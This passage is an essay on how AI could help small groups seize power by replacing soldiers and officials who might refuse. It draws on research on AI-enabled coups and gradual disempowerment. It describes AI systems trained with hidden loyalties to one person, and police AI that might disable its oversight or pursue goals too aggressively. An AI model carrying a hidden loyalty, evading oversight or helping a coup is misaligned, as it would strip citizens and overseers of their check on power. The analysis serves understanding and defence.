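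Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China built its digital system on top of neighbourhood committees, local police stations and party cadres. A government without such a network can now buy cameras and software as a package and gain some of the same knowledge, but it would still have to recruit people to make arrests. A search found no study of AI policing from the second half of 2026, so the technology may already do more than Carrozza and colleagues describe.

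### The power to refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why those remaining people matter. Nobody can seize a country alone, because a plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the power on, and any of them may refuse. Germany's Kapp Putsch of 1920 collapsed after a few days, when civil servants would not cooperate and workers held a general strike. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed after an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament.

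AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group might exploit this. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Developers could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others then deploy. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or design weapons.

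A calculation, which is not theirs, illustrates the advantage. If a plot needs *n* people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of *n*. That is about 0.7% for 500 people and about 82% for 20. Real people influence one another, and one leak does not always stop a coup, but the calculation suggests why a plotter would want machines instead of accomplices.

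Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), reach a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. States respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Officials and companies could replace each of these with machines for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival. Elections might continue, but their results would matter less to a government that had become the rentier state Sun fears and relied on machines for its security.

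History gives some reason to doubt how much protection soldiers' refusal provides. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army removed him and found other commanders. More recently, a Ukrainian corps told Rushton (*Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, 2026) that lower-level Russian commanders with a deadline could not stop an attack even when it was failing. If this enemy account is accurate, strict hierarchy can suppress refusal without automation. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a more effective check in some countries than in others.

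Automation also makes rulers depend on new groups of people. According to Just Security, some Ukrainian brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them, and engineers constantly update designs to keep up with enemy jamming. A ruler with a robot army would depend on chip makers, technicians and whoever could change its software, and a few hundred of them might be able to disable it. But he could pay and watch a few hundred specialists much more easily than a million conscripts, and the specialists' interests might be very different from everyone else's. Their leverage would also shrink if AI took over the repairs and updates.

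The machines may not obey. Weber worries that police AI could disable its oversight or pursue a goal too aggressively, which would give a cautious ruler reason to keep human officers. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. These measures could restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers once provided, but only if the person planning the coup could not retrain the systems or replace the auditors. At least some of the people in charge of the AI would therefore still have to be willing to refuse him.
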